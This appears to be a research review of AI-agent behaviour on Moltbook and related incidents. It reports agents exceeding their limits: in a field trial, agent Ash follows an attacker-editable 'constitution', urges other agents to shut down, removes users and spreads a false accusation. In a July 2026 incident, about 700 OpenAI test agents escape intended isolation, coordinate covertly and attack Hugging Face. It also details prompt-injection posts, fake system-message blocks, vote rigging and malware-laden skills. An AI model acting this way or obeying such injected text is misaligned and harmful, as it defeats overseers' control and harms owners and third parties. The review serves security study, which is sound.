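The studies agree closely, given their different samples. Reciprocity may be higher in the later data because accounts had more time to return a comment. Reciprocity on Moltbook is far below the 22% to 60% that Zerhoudi and colleagues cite for human platforms. However, the lowest of those figures counts mutual following on Twitter, which is easier than writing a comment. The crawlers also missed some deep replies because Moltbook's server did not supply long threads in full.

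In 85.6% of threads with comments, no comment received a reply, and 91.4% of authors never commented under their own post. Zerhoudi and colleagues used a language model trained on human debates to judge whether comments engaged with the post. The model classified 64.6% of cases as having no argumentative connection, 34.2% as support and 0.01% as disagreement. In deeper threads, later comments increasingly repeated earlier ones.

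The median first comment arrived after 55 seconds, which the researchers attribute to automated accounts that are always on. Ordinary agents that each check the site every half-hour could also produce this speed, since 10,000 of them would make an average of more than five visits per second.

The site's instructions partly explain why agents rarely returned to threads they had started. Until about 1 March, the heartbeat checklist had no step for answering replies to an agent's own posts, so an agent that followed it exactly would rarely return to a thread, however well it could argue. The new version made replies the first priority, but the share of threads in which the original poster took part did not rise in the following four days of data (13.1% before, 12.7% after).

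Flat threads are poor evidence that ideas did not spread from agent to agent. Li found that 85.9% of first contacts between accounts came through new posts in the feed. An agent could read a post there, adopt its idea and write a new post without replying to the first. Li concludes that people had broadcast the material about consciousness, because 88.3% of it was in top-level posts. The same pattern would appear if agents were passing the idea on by posting, since the checklist encouraged new posts.

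Li also estimates that human influence halves within 0.58 steps of a reply chain. That estimate is based largely on comment length, which fell from an average of 119 words in posts by human-influenced accounts to 16 words two replies down. Length doesn't show whether a reply preserves a claim, so the estimate is weak evidence about whether a message survives.

### Whether feedback changed later posts

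Feng and colleagues offer the most direct evidence that upvotes influenced what individual accounts posted. They identified each account's most upvoted post and compared the posts before it with the posts after it. Of the 9,214 accounts with a usable self-description, 71.0% wrote posts that were less similar to that description afterwards. Average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. The researchers conclude that social rewards lead agents to depart from their stated identities.

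The passage of time alone could explain this result. In the same data, accounts' posts drifted from their self-descriptions during the first week whether or not the accounts had a popular post in between. Token-creation code, which does not resemble any account's self-description, made up 57.2% of all posts, most of it in the single burst on 9 February. An account that had a popular post in launch week and later posted this code would appear to have changed because of the upvotes. A convincing test would assign upvotes at random, as Muchnik and colleagues did on a human site in 2013.

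The evidence that upvotes led to more posting has a similar weakness. The accounts with the most karma, Moltbook's running score of approval, made about 60% of their posts after their most popular one. For accounts near the middle of the ranking, the share was about 35%, so they posted less after their most popular post than before it. Agents could also learn little from votes. Zerhoudi and colleagues found almost no relationship between a post's length and its upvotes, and 97.3% of comments received no upvotes.

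Later summaries state the claim more strongly. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) lists among earlier findings that agents "shift content toward upvoted patterns". But Feng and colleagues measured movement away from agents' self-descriptions, which is not necessarily movement towards popular content.

They also report that conflict spread within threads. On posts that attacked another agent, 13.7% of comments were hostile, compared with 3.6% on other posts. Commenters may have copied the post's tone, or the subject may have provoked both the author and the commenters. Agents running on the same model are especially likely to react to a subject in the same way.

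The token posts did produce one clear response in communities unrelated to crypto, where Feng and colleagues found 886 posts that discussed the flood in ordinary language. Of these, 305 were complaints, such as "my feed is 90% JSON blobs". Whoever wrote them had evidently noticed what others were posting. The flood itself might have been contagion, since each post contained the exact line a reader would need to copy, but a few operators with scripts could have produced the same surge. The daily totals are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

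### Human theatre or human-run fleets

Commentators drew very different conclusions from the same posts. During launch week, Elon Musk saw "the very early stages of the singularity", and Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called Moltbook one of the most incredible "takeoff-adjacent" things he had seen. Karpathy later called it "a dumpster fire" and advised people not to install the software on their own computers. Willison called the content "complete slop" and said the agents were replaying science fiction from their training data, but he also saw evidence that agents had become much more powerful.

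Willison and Li both reject the idea that the agents had developed minds of their own. Li thinks people staged the alarming posts, while Willison thinks the models can write such posts unaided because their training data contain many of them. The difference matters for safety because removing the human pranksters would stop the posts only if Li is right.

Human authorship weakens the most dramatic interpretation, that agents spontaneously turned against people. It is less reassuring about manipulation, because a message written by a person can still mislead the agents that read it. Someone who controls many accounts can also post the kind of unanimous comments that made false posts more persuasive in the heartbeat experiment.

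Li found that four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, 32.4% of all those collected by 5 February, and that they posted nearly all of them on that day. When two of the accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. They mostly commented on new posts with few upvotes, where an early comment is easy to see. Li infers that a single operator ran all four accounts, but acknowledges that their comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts, which is evidence against this. The four accounts' share of comments then fell to 0.5%, which Li attributes to action by the site.

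Such a fleet's potential influence depends on how many of the remaining accounts were agents that read their feeds. If many were scripts, the operator had a smaller audience than the site's figures suggested. Li argues that people brought manipulation techniques to Moltbook from human social media, and that agents did not learn them from one another. The evidence that people brought them is fairly good, but Li did not test whether agents that read manipulative posts later used the same techniques.

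## Observational studies of manipulation on Moltbook

Four studies counted manipulative or risky posts in Moltbook's first weeks, and two of them also classified the replies. All four relied on public text and had no record of what agents did on their owners' machines.

*When Agents Talk* (2026), by the security firm 10a Labs, classed 18.28% of posts as toxic, manipulative or malicious. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (Manik and Wang, 2026) searched for wording that could prompt other agents to act. *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (2026), by Riegler and Gautam of the Norwegian research institute Simula, counted posts with embedded instructions for agents. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) measured broad safety themes as well as attacks. The paper's slides for a workshop at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, highlight that 17.0% of replies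 to attacks were philosophical and 7.5% were defensive.

| Study | Posts and dates | What it counted | Share of posts | Method | Human check |
|---|---|---|---:|---|---|
| 10a Labs | 228,684, 28 January to 13 February | Toxic, manipulative or malicious content | 18.28% | Language model | About 400 posts, plus those flagged as malicious |
| Manik and Wang | 39,026, dates not given | Action-inducing wording | 18.4% | Word list | None described |
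| Riegler and Gautam | 19,802, 28 to 31 January | Embedded instructions to agents | 2.6% | Apparently text patterns | None described |
| Zhang, Mei and colleagues | 137,485, 28 January to 5 February | Safety themes | 28.7% | Keywords | None described |
| Zhang, Mei and colleagues | The same posts | Attacks | About 4% | Text patterns | None described |

The last three studies are not independent, because they all used data from a public monitoring project that Riegler and Gautam had built.

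### Why the figures differ

The figures of 18.28% and 18.4% are almost identical but measure different things. Manik and Wang made a list of words common in instructions, such as "do", "use", "run", "should" and "how to". They scored each post by dividing the number of these words by the post's length, and classified any post with a score above zero as action-inducing. "You should get some rest" is therefore action-inducing, with a score of 0.2, while a malicious command without any of the listed words would score zero. They acknowledge that the score does not measure harmful intent.

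10a Labs tried to judge the purpose of posts, using a language model to set aside the harmless ones and sort most of the rest into three classes. Toxic posts (3.70% of the total) contain insults or hatred. Manipulative posts (12.88%) use covert pressure, false authority or urgency, and this class also includes flattery and anti-human rhetoric. Malicious posts (1.48%) involve scams, credential theft or harmful commands. Some told agents to run a sign-up command from an unknown server. Others offered free access to a language model through a stranger's service, which could read everything the agent sent.

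Most of the 18.28% therefore comes from the manipulative class, which is also the least reliable. Experts reviewed about 400 posts and used their disagreements with the model to improve its instructions. They disagreed with it most often about manipulation, and 10a Labs warns that this class may include posts that don't belong in it. The company reports no error rate. The malicious class is more reliable because a cybersecurity expert reviewed the posts that the model had flagged. But one of its largest clusters consists of predictions that civilisation will collapse, which fit poorly with a definition based on technical exploitation.

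Zhang, Mei and colleagues applied two definitions to the same posts and got very different results. The 28.7% figure covers themes such as ethics, consciousness and protection against attacks, so it includes both attacks and warnings about them. The keywords flagged 74% of posts in a community about sport, which suggests they were too broad. A similar search found crypto terms in 55.5% of posts, partly because the terms included "MOLT", which is part of the site's name. Riegler and Gautam put crypto content at 19.3%.

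The studies also classify attacks differently. Zhang, Mei and colleagues classed 3.7% of attacks as prompt injection and 61.5% as API injection, which they define as text containing ready-made commands for the site's server. Riegler and Gautam's main example of prompt injection contains such commands, so Zhang, Mei and colleagues might have classed it as API injection.

The following table applies the published definitions to five invented posts. The results are approximate because the full keyword lists could change some of them.

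| Invented post | Manik and Wang | Zhang, Mei and colleagues, themes | Zhang, Mei and colleagues, attacks | 10a Labs, harmful | 10a Labs, malicious | Riegler and Gautam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hello, I'm new here." | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| "You should back up your files." | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| "Am I conscious, or only pretending?" | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| "Humans are our jailers. Disobey them." | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
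| A greeting with a hidden order to reveal the reader's key | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Share flagged | 20% | 60% | 40% | 40% | 20% | 20% |

The first and last methods each flag one post in five, but they flag different posts.

Measured rates also depend on the period studied. Zhang, Mei and colleagues found that attacks reached 20% of content on the second day and then settled at about 4%. According to Weidener and colleagues, a study by Jiang and colleagues used a five-level toxicity scale and found that harmful content rose to 66.71% during peak traffic.

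One day's spam could also greatly change the harmful share. Feng and colleagues counted more token-creation posts on 9 February alone than the total number of posts 10a Labs collected in 17 days, so the company's data must omit many of these posts. If it had added them all, the harmful share would have been about 7% with the code classed as harmless, or 68% with the code classed as a scam.

### How much came from one operator

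According to the abstract of the Simula report, one malicious actor accounted for 61% of API injection attempts and 86% of manipulation content. These percentages come from small counts, 17 of 28 comments and 18 of 21 pattern matches. The actor, an account named after Adolf Hitler, told readers that their hesitation was "trained compliance" and gave them a command for following the account. Riegler and Gautam collected 2,812 comments, about 1% of the number the site reported at the time, so they may have missed many similar comments from other accounts.

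Prompt injection was less concentrated in the Simula data. The most active account, thehackerman, wrote 60 of the 506 posts containing it (12%). *Lessons from Moltbook* (Tran, 2026), a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, attributes most of the prompt injection to one actor, which the Simula counts do not support.

A larger collection from 10a Labs makes Tran's claim more plausible, though for a different actor. It contains 7,179 posts from thehackerman and a second account, Hackerclaw, all made on 31 January, including 4,999 in a single minute. Of these, 1,884 contained a block disguised as a system message, with fake commands to upvote posts and follow accounts. That is nearly four times the number of injection posts in the Simula data. 10a Labs thinks one operator probably controlled both accounts, but it does not report the total number of prompt injection posts,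 so the operator's share cannot be calculated.

If all 7,179 posts counted as harmful, they made up 17% of the harmful posts, and without them the harmful rate would have been 15.6% instead of 18.28%. The largest cluster of malicious posts contained only about 200, so the classifier seems to have put most of the injections in a milder class, unless 10a Labs removed duplicates before clustering. The 1.48% figure may therefore omit much of the site's prompt injection.

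Riegler said in Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale* that the most manipulative accounts had instructions to behave as they did. The abstract of the Simula report describes the accounts' techniques as "both effective and scalable". The volume of posts supports "scalable", but the researchers did not measure whether any agent obeyed.

### Whether manipulative posts drew more engagement

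Zhang, Mei and colleagues found that attack posts averaged 309.3 points and other posts 51.3, and they conclude that the site's ranking amplified hostile content. Attack posts also drew about twice as many comments (8.0 compared with 3.8). They class the four highest-scoring posts, which had between 585,886 and 730,718 points, as social engineering, or manipulation of the reader. One was called "Awakening Code: Breaking Free from Human Chains".

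There are good reasons to doubt these scores. The highest is 27 times the number of agents in the data, although an account's second upvote on a post is supposed to cancel its first. The site had many more registered accounts, but one person could create them in bulk. A post called "The Scoreboard is Fake" described another way to cheat and included working code that sent 50 votes from one account at once. The server may accept several of these votes before it has recorded the first. The Wiz researcher Gal Nagli also found that an outsider could pose as any agent and edit any post, as Fortune (2026) reported.

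The score of one leading post fell so much that its votes were probably fake. On 31 January, Riegler and Gautam recorded 65,306 upvotes for "THE AI MANIFESTO: TOTAL PURGE" and suggested that vote manipulation might explain such totals. A post with the same title and author has a score of 190 in Zhang, Mei and colleagues' data, which run to 5 February. If it is the same post, downvotes cannot explain the difference, because Zerhoudi and colleagues counted only 19,340 downvotes on all posts up to 9 March. The site may have removed fake votes. The most upvoted post in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data had 7,858 upvotes, so the totals above 700,000 had also disappeared.

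The sixfold difference would be fragile even if every vote were real, because a few posts hold a large share of the points. *Agents in the Wild* reports an average of 34.3 points for 76,359 crypto posts and 96.3 for the other 61,126, which implies about 8.5 million points in total. The top four posts hold 2.8 million of these. Attack posts average 309.3 points and the rest 51.3, so a total of 8.5 million implies that about 5,600 of the 137,485 posts are attack posts.

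Those 5,600 posts would have a total of 1.7 million points, less than the top four posts combined. The comparison can therefore have included at most two of the four as attacks, although the paper labels all four as social engineering. Without the top four, attack posts could have scored between about 1.2 and 10 times as much as other posts, depending on which of the four were counted as attacks.

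Comment counts are also unreliable. Three of the top four posts came from the four most active accounts in the data. Those four accounts wrote 28% of all comments and are probably the ones Li suspects of having a single operator. Across the site, 51.2% of comments were copies of templates. Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* adds that the list of popular posts hardly changed for weeks, so agents kept commenting on the same posts.

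Fake votes can still help an attacker because agents that fetch the list of popular posts read whatever ranks highest, so a high score may increase a post's exposure even if no reader agreed with it. Spinner and Illingworth, in *We sent an undercover agent to lurk on Moltbook*, describe a post that apologised for tricking agents into upvoting it. Its 26,729 upvotes would be strong evidence of uptake if they were real, but they almost equal the total number of agents in the data of Zhang, Mei and colleagues.

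### Warnings and other replies

Manik and Wang found that warnings made up a larger share of replies to action-inducing posts than of replies to other posts. Endorsements were slightly less common under action-inducing posts, and toxic replies were rare in both groups. Manik and Wang interpret the warnings as agents enforcing norms without a moderator.

The main argument that this was spontaneous is that agents were more cautious where caution was needed. Other findings fit this interpretation. Posts about malicious skills and whether to trust other people's code were the third-largest group among the most discussed posts in the 10a Labs data. In the study by Zhang, Mei and colleagues, defensive replies to attacks (7.5%) were more common than compliant ones (4.9%). When Zenity Labs showed a copy of the feed to agents running on GPT-5.2 and Claude models, the agents largely ignored crude injections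 and sometimes downvoted posts that looked like spam.

Warnings may also protect later readers. In the experiment with OpenClaw's heartbeat, false posts were much less successful when at least one comment expressed doubt.

However, the evidence that warnings were selective is weak. Manik and Wang had only 5,712 comments for 39,026 posts, and they identified warnings by keywords such as "unsafe" and "risky". If one agent posts "You should run your agent in a sandbox" and another replies "Agreed, anything else is risky", this method would count the reply as a warning against the post, although the agents agree. The abstract describes the difference between the two groups of posts as significant, but the results section reports no statistical test.

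Agents may also issue similar warnings without influencing one another, because developers trained their models to be careful about security. To show that the agents were enforcing a norm, researchers could test whether accounts that received warnings later posted fewer risky instructions than similar accounts that received none.

The philosophical replies are harder to interpret. Zhang, Mei and colleagues argue that training agents to be thoughtful leads them to treat attacks as interesting ideas. But many of the attacks were essays about freedom or consciousness, so a reply could count as philosophical just for staying on the subject, even if it rejected the appeal. The paper does not report how often replies to ordinary posts were philosophical. Some of the philosophical replies may also have come from scripts, since one "contemplation" text appeared 10,637 times and made up 3% of all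 comments. About 70% of replies to attacks were not philosophical, defensive or compliant.

Agents' replies may not match their actions. An agent could run a command and then warn others about it, or obey without leaving a reply for researchers to count. In the experiment with self-copying instructions, some agents changed their own files despite a written rule against it. Replies that claim compliance are also uncertain evidence, because an agent can write "Done!" without having done anything.

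Many attacks probably received no warning. If each reply had an independent 7.5% chance of being defensive, a post with eight replies would have a 54% chance of receiving no warning (0.925⁸). Any agent that read the post before a warning appeared would also miss it. Agents also made little use of downvotes, the site's other means of expressing disapproval. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99.1% of posts had no downvotes and that the number of downvotes was 0.6% of the number of upvotes. They estimate that downvotes usually make up 10% to 20% of votes on Reddit.

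### From exposure to harm

These studies provide good evidence of exposure, the first of the four steps to systemic harm by contagion, but not of the other three. According to Zenity Labs, the heartbeat instructions had agents fetch the 15 newest posts in their feed. If harmful posts were spread evenly, the 10a Labs figures would give an agent a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful post per visit, and a 20% chance of seeing a malicious one. At six visits a day, the daily chance of seeing a malicious post would be about 74%. The real chance was probably lower for many agents because some campaigns posted in short bursts. None of the studies had server records of which posts each agent actually fetched.

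The studies cannot show whether manipulation changed what agents did. Manik and Wang acknowledge that they do not know whether any agent carried out an instruction, and 10a Labs did not try to measure changes in behaviour. In a few cases, however, obedience would have been visible on the site. One post contained a hidden instruction to reply with "PINEAPPLE" and the reader's username, so such replies would have been fairly good evidence that agents had obeyed. Zhang, Mei and colleagues describe the post but do not report how many agents replied that way.

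The study also found 572 strings that looked like access keys, in text from 101 accounts. Some may have been real keys that agents disclosed, but a pattern search cannot distinguish a working key from a made-up one. The study does not link the strings to any message the agents had read.

Identical posts are ambiguous evidence that content spread from one account to another, both here and in the flood of 9 February. Zhang, Mei and colleagues found the same token-creation code 2,411 times under 136 account names and attribute it to a coordinated operation. With the server's logs, researchers could check whether each account had fetched the code before posting it.

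Riegler and Gautam rated the overall risk as critical because of what such attacks could do to agents with access to accounts and money. None of the four studies documents a loss to an owner or anyone else outside Moltbook.

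## Security failures and field trials with connected agents

An attacker can target many agents at once, rather than persuading them one by one, if they all read from the same server or install software from the same registry. Around the time of Moltbook's launch, strangers could read and change the site's database, and hundreds of skills on the ClawHub registry led to malware.

### The open database

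Moltbook kept its accounts, posts and messages in a database on the hosting service Supabase. The site sent each visitor's browser a Supabase key. Supabase intends this key to be public, which is safe if the database has rules that limit what each user may see or change. Moltbook had no such rules. *Hacking Moltbook* reports that Wiz's researchers found the key within minutes of browsing the site and gained full access to the database without logging in. Schlicht had said publicly that AI wrote all of the site's code.

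Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security firm Dvuln, found the same fault independently, and 404 Media reported it. According to Tech Newsday's *Moltbook backend misconfiguration allowed takeover of AI agents*, 404 Media confirmed that the agents' keys were accessible and carried out a demonstration with O'Reilly's permission.

Wiz counted about 4.75 million exposed records, including the keys of 1.5 million registered agents, about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. Some of the conversations contained keys for other services, including OpenAI's, so an error at Moltbook could cost the agents' owners money on those services. Fewer than 1.5 million working agents were at risk, since most registered accounts had probably never posted.

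A stolen Moltbook key does not give an intruder access to the owner's computer. To get that access, the intruder would still have to write instructions that the agent reads and follows.

Wiz contacted the site at 21:48 UTC on 31 January. The first fix, at 23:29, closed the tables that held agents' keys and owners' details, and the second, at 00:13, closed the private messages. At 00:31 Wiz found it could still change posts. The site blocked this at 00:44 and closed the last tables at 01:00, a little over three hours after first contact. The site also reset every agent's key, which cancelled any keys that someone had already copied.

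Wiz reports no proven misuse but warns that the fault raises doubts about the posts, votes and karma scores from the period when the database was open. The server's logs might show whether anyone else edited posts, but Wiz doesn't cite any logs. Research on the site is also in doubt, because all the posts that Riegler and Gautam studied date from before the fix and outsiders could have altered any of them.

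### Why write access matters more than a leak

Wiz tested write access by replacing the title and text of an existing post. Anyone could have done the same to any other post. Wiz considers this a far greater risk than the leak, because agents may act on what they read.

An altered post enters the context window of every agent that fetches it, whereas a stolen email address does no harm until someone uses it. The altered post also keeps its original author, score and approving comments. An intruder who edited a popular post would therefore gain the apparent agreement that made false posts persuasive in the heartbeat experiment, although some agents might notice that the comments no longer matched the text.

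If 20,000 agents read an altered post and 1% of them obey it, the attack affects 200 agents at once, even if none of them passes anything on. With the same 1% uptake and 50 readers per message, the average outbreak in the branching model involved only two agents. Keeping the reproduction number below one therefore does little to limit an attack through the server.

The leaked keys gave a slower form of write access. Okta's *Agents run amok* points out that someone with a popular agent's key could use its account to promote a crypto fraud. Control of the site's instruction file, which Willison had warned about, would have been worse than either kind of write access, but Wiz demonstrated only changes to posts.

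### Malicious skills on ClawHub

On 1 February, Koi Security (2026) reported that it had checked all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them apparently from a single campaign. A typical example offered to track a crypto wallet or summarise YouTube videos, but its instructions required installing another program first. On a Mac, this was Atomic Stealer, malware that criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month and that copies passwords, crypto wallets and personal files. Two other skills had a back door hidden among hundreds of lines of working code for searching a betting market.

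Other counts are hard to reconcile with Koi's. The researcher Paul McCarty found 386 malicious skills in the first days of February, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of Malicious Crypto Trading Add-Ons Found in Moltbot/OpenClaw*. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) says the security firm Antiy had counted at least 1,184 by 5 February, from 12 accounts, one of which had published 677. Koi had counted only 824 by 16 February, when ClawHub had more than 10,700 skills. The firms may have used different criteria, or Antiy may have included skills that ClawHub had already removed. By Koi's count, the number of malicious skills more than doubled, but their share of the registry fell from 12% to 8%.

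Koi names no confirmed victims. One publisher's malicious skills had almost 7,000 downloads, but attackers inflated download counts to make their skills rank higher. O'Reilly had shown that this tactic works. Many people downloaded a demonstration skill after O'Reilly inflated its popularity. In August, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported a Zenity Labs figure of 1.7 million downloads for one family of skills. The attackers had cloned other skills and later added code to steal credentials, so some of those downloads may predate the harmful code. A download also does not establish that an agent ran the skill.

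A marketplace spreads damage because a single upload reaches everyone who installs it. The skill can then use whatever files, logins and money the agent can use, and no agent has to contact another. *After the Party* (2026), a study of the registry, found that the top 10% of skills received 46.93% of all downloads. An attacker could therefore reach far more machines by taking over a popular skill than by publishing a new one under an unknown name.

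The publisher may also be able to change what a skill does after people have installed it. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes skills that sent agents to a text-sharing page, where the attacker could replace the commands at any time. Another skill fetched a list of financial products from its publisher's server before answering any question, then recommended products through links that earned the publisher a commission. Removing a skill from ClawHub does not clean the machines that already have it. Some early malicious skills set up scheduled tasks that kept running after the machine's owner had deleted the skill.

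McCarty said he contacted the OpenClaw team several times and that Steinberger replied that he had too much to do to address the problem. Later in February, ClawHub began scanning every skill with VirusTotal, a malware-checking service. ClawHub blocks skills that the scan marks as malicious, labels suspicious ones and rescans active skills daily. The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system* notes that the scan cannot catch prompt injection, which may consist of only ordinary sentences.

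Unit 42 still found five unblocked malicious skills between February and May. One included a file with 22 megabytes of padding, which made it too large for many scanners to process. ClawHub deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them. The number of malicious skills that remain is uncertain because detection tools give inconsistent results. In *After the Party*, three scanners gave conflicting results for 23,702 (38%) of the 61,990 skills that all three had checked.

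One of the five skills organised many agents into a financial scheme by directing them to pool cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet. The operator bought a new token at the lowest price before giving any to the agents, and outside buyers could then mistake the agents' activity for real demand. Harm could plausibly reach people outside the network this way, but Unit 42 does not say how many agents took part or how much anyone lost. The agents acted together because they followed the same file, so the scheme is not evidence of contagion.

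### A field trial with six agents

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) tested how six OpenClaw agents behaved when people and other agents could contact them freely. Each agent had its own virtual machine, persistent memory, an email account and access to a Discord server. Each agent could also run any command and rewrite its own instructions. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn ran on Kimi K2.5 and shared one server, while Doug and Mira ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and shared another. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

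People started most of the agents' actions, and scheduled tasks often failed to run. The trial therefore reveals more about how agents respond to messages than about what they do unprompted. The table below lists the main cases in which one agent contacted or tried to influence another.

| Agents | What passed between them | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Doug to Mira | How to download research papers | Mira adapted the method and downloaded a paper |
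| Doug to Mira | A warning about a researcher's requests | Mira said it would stop complying with them |
| Ash and Flux | Replies to each other's messages | The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens |
| Ash to Jarvis | A link to rules that an outsider could edit | No harmful action by Jarvis |
| Ash to Flux | An email meant to make Flux shut down | No shutdown |

The case involving Jarvis began when a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and to save a link to it in memory. The researcher could still edit the document online and later added "holidays" with special rules, which Ash followed. On a "security test day", Ash tried to get other agents to shut down, and when the researcher added a list of banned members, Ash removed people from the server. Ash also gave Jarvis the link. Shapira and colleagues describe Ash's sharing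 of the link as unprompted, but also say that other agents had asked about the constitution.

In a related case, a researcher posed as Ash's owner and accused an invented person of planning violence. Ash emailed the accusation to its contacts within minutes and tried to post it on Moltbook, but its account there was suspended. Researchers received the message, but the paper does not report that any agent repeated it.

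The nine-day exchange was an attempt to reproduce an earlier incident, in which Ash and Flux seemed unable to stop answering each other and an owner shut Flux down in alarm. It later emerged that a person had been prompting them every few messages. This time, a researcher told each agent to answer whenever the other posted. The two agents then designed a system for coordinating agents, and Flux set up a permanent background task to check for new messages from Ash.

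Some attacks failed. One researcher asked an agent to publish a fake system notice with hidden instructions for other agents to reveal their identifiers and spread a false warning. The agent decoded the text and refused. It also refused when the researcher put similar instructions in an image.

The best evidence of uptake comes from Doug and Mira. Mira's download worked, which shows that its actions changed as well as its words. Mira's promise to be more careful is weaker evidence because the paper describes no later test of it. Giving Jarvis the link exposed a second agent to the attacker's rules, but in the constitution and accusation cases the researchers document harmful actions by Ash and none by an agent that Ash had contacted. The abstract's claim of "cross-agent propagation of unsafe practices" is therefore stronger than these cases support.

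Shapira and colleagues say they wanted to establish that serious failures can occur, not to estimate how often. One well-documented case is enough for that. The trial cannot be used to calculate a failure rate, because the researchers looked for weaknesses and did not record every failed attempt. Several of them tried and failed to impersonate an owner before someone found a method that worked. The trial also cannot show which model is safer. Ash, which runs on Kimi, sent the harmful messages, and the helpful exchanges were between agents on Claude, but the two groups faced different people and largely different tests.

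### Ordinary software faults

These failures are arguably familiar software faults that happen to involve AI. This is largely true of the Moltbook leak, since any website with the same missing rules would have exposed its users, and the remedy was a standard database setting. Attackers also planted malicious packages in registries of ordinary code long before ClawHub existed, and Koi itself describes skills as "just software with a trust wrapper". McCarty compares the ClawHub campaign to a known scam in which attackers persuade people to run a harmful command. Some of the campaign's victims may have been owners who pasted the command themselves.

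The objection is weaker for what happens after an intruder gets in. An ordinary program that fetches an edited forum post displays it, while an agent may follow instructions in it. Ash also began by making an ordinary mistake, trusting a document that someone else could change. But Ash then explained the document to other agents in its own words, and they could have adopted its rules without any further software fault. Mira's change of policy also depended on reading and acting on a message, in this case from Doug, so cutting off communication between agents would remove some protection too.

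Shapira and colleagues separate faults that better engineering can probably fix from those that may require a different design. They put prompt injection in the second group because a language model cannot reliably tell instructions from other text. Engineering can still limit the damage, as the sandbox did in the experiment with self-copying instructions.

### Verified identity

Several of these failures involved impersonation. When a researcher changed a Discord display name to that of Ash's owner, Ash noticed that the account's permanent ID was wrong and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash accepted the name and followed orders to delete its memory and instruction files. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent ID in the agent's standing instructions. They warn that this is harder when an agent works across many services,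 and favour cryptographic checks or several independent proofs of identity.

Identity checks could also help on forums and marketplaces. ClawHub required only that a publisher's account be more than a week old. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* notes that nothing distinguished the 12 malicious publishers from honest new ones in advance. If publishers had to prove who they were, a ban would be harder to evade, and one person would find it harder to post approving comments from many accounts. The US standards agency NIST made agent identity and authorisation priorities of a programme it announced in February 2026.

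An identity check can fail if someone else has obtained the credential it relies on. With the leaked Moltbook keys, an intruder could have posted from a genuine account. The agents Doug and Mira faced a similar problem when a researcher emailed them, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. They rightly disbelieved the email, but they checked it by asking the Discord account, where an impostor would also have answered. Each agent treated the other's agreement as further support, although both relied on the same account.

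An agent with a valid identity may still have been manipulated. Ash itself sent Jarvis the link, so Jarvis could have verified the sender and still received the attacker's rules. A check on the document would have been more useful. If Ash had saved a fixed copy of the constitution, the researcher could not have added holidays to it later, though Ash might still have agreed to harmful rules at the start.

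## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by cooperating agents

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they found a way to leave messages for one another and worked together for days. Studies of Moltbook relied on public posts alone, but investigators of this attack could also see what many agents read, how they reasoned about it and what they did next.

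### Who investigated, and on what terms

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest outside account. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI in three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

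OpenAI gave the investigators the contents of the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' runs. The transcripts included chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. The first 285 or so transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity, and OpenAI supplied a much larger set after the investigators pointed out the gap. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and could trace 93 to the exact step at which an agent wrote them, and nearly all the rest to a likely author.

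OpenAI also limited the investigation to seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the investigators' data came from 7 July or later. They could not examine how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and it allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, so the investigators paraphrased the others. They say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it.

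The investigators could not question the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it. They had too much text to read themselves, so they left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, although agents running on that model had joined the attack. Sol made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The quoted messages are therefore stronger evidence than the counts of how often agents did something. Claims that agents never did something are weaker than either.

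### From a message board to an attack

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data called the flag. The test's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into that way, which means many of the agents had an impossible task. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI calls its "highly-persistent internal model", and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

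According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. OpenAI staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board and decided that the evaluation could continue. The main events after that are listed below, with times in UTC.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 July | OpenAI replaces the service that agents had used for messages, which erases the old ones |
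| 7 July | OpenAI begins launching tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents |
| 8 July, evening | An agent that later calls itself PHASEONE10841 starts the main board |
| 10 July, morning | Agent 38148c finds working Hugging Face credentials |
| 11 July, early morning | The same agent gains access to files on a Hugging Face server, and hundreds of agents join the attack |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many agents, including leading coordinators, stop at the same moment |
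| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out the remaining agents |

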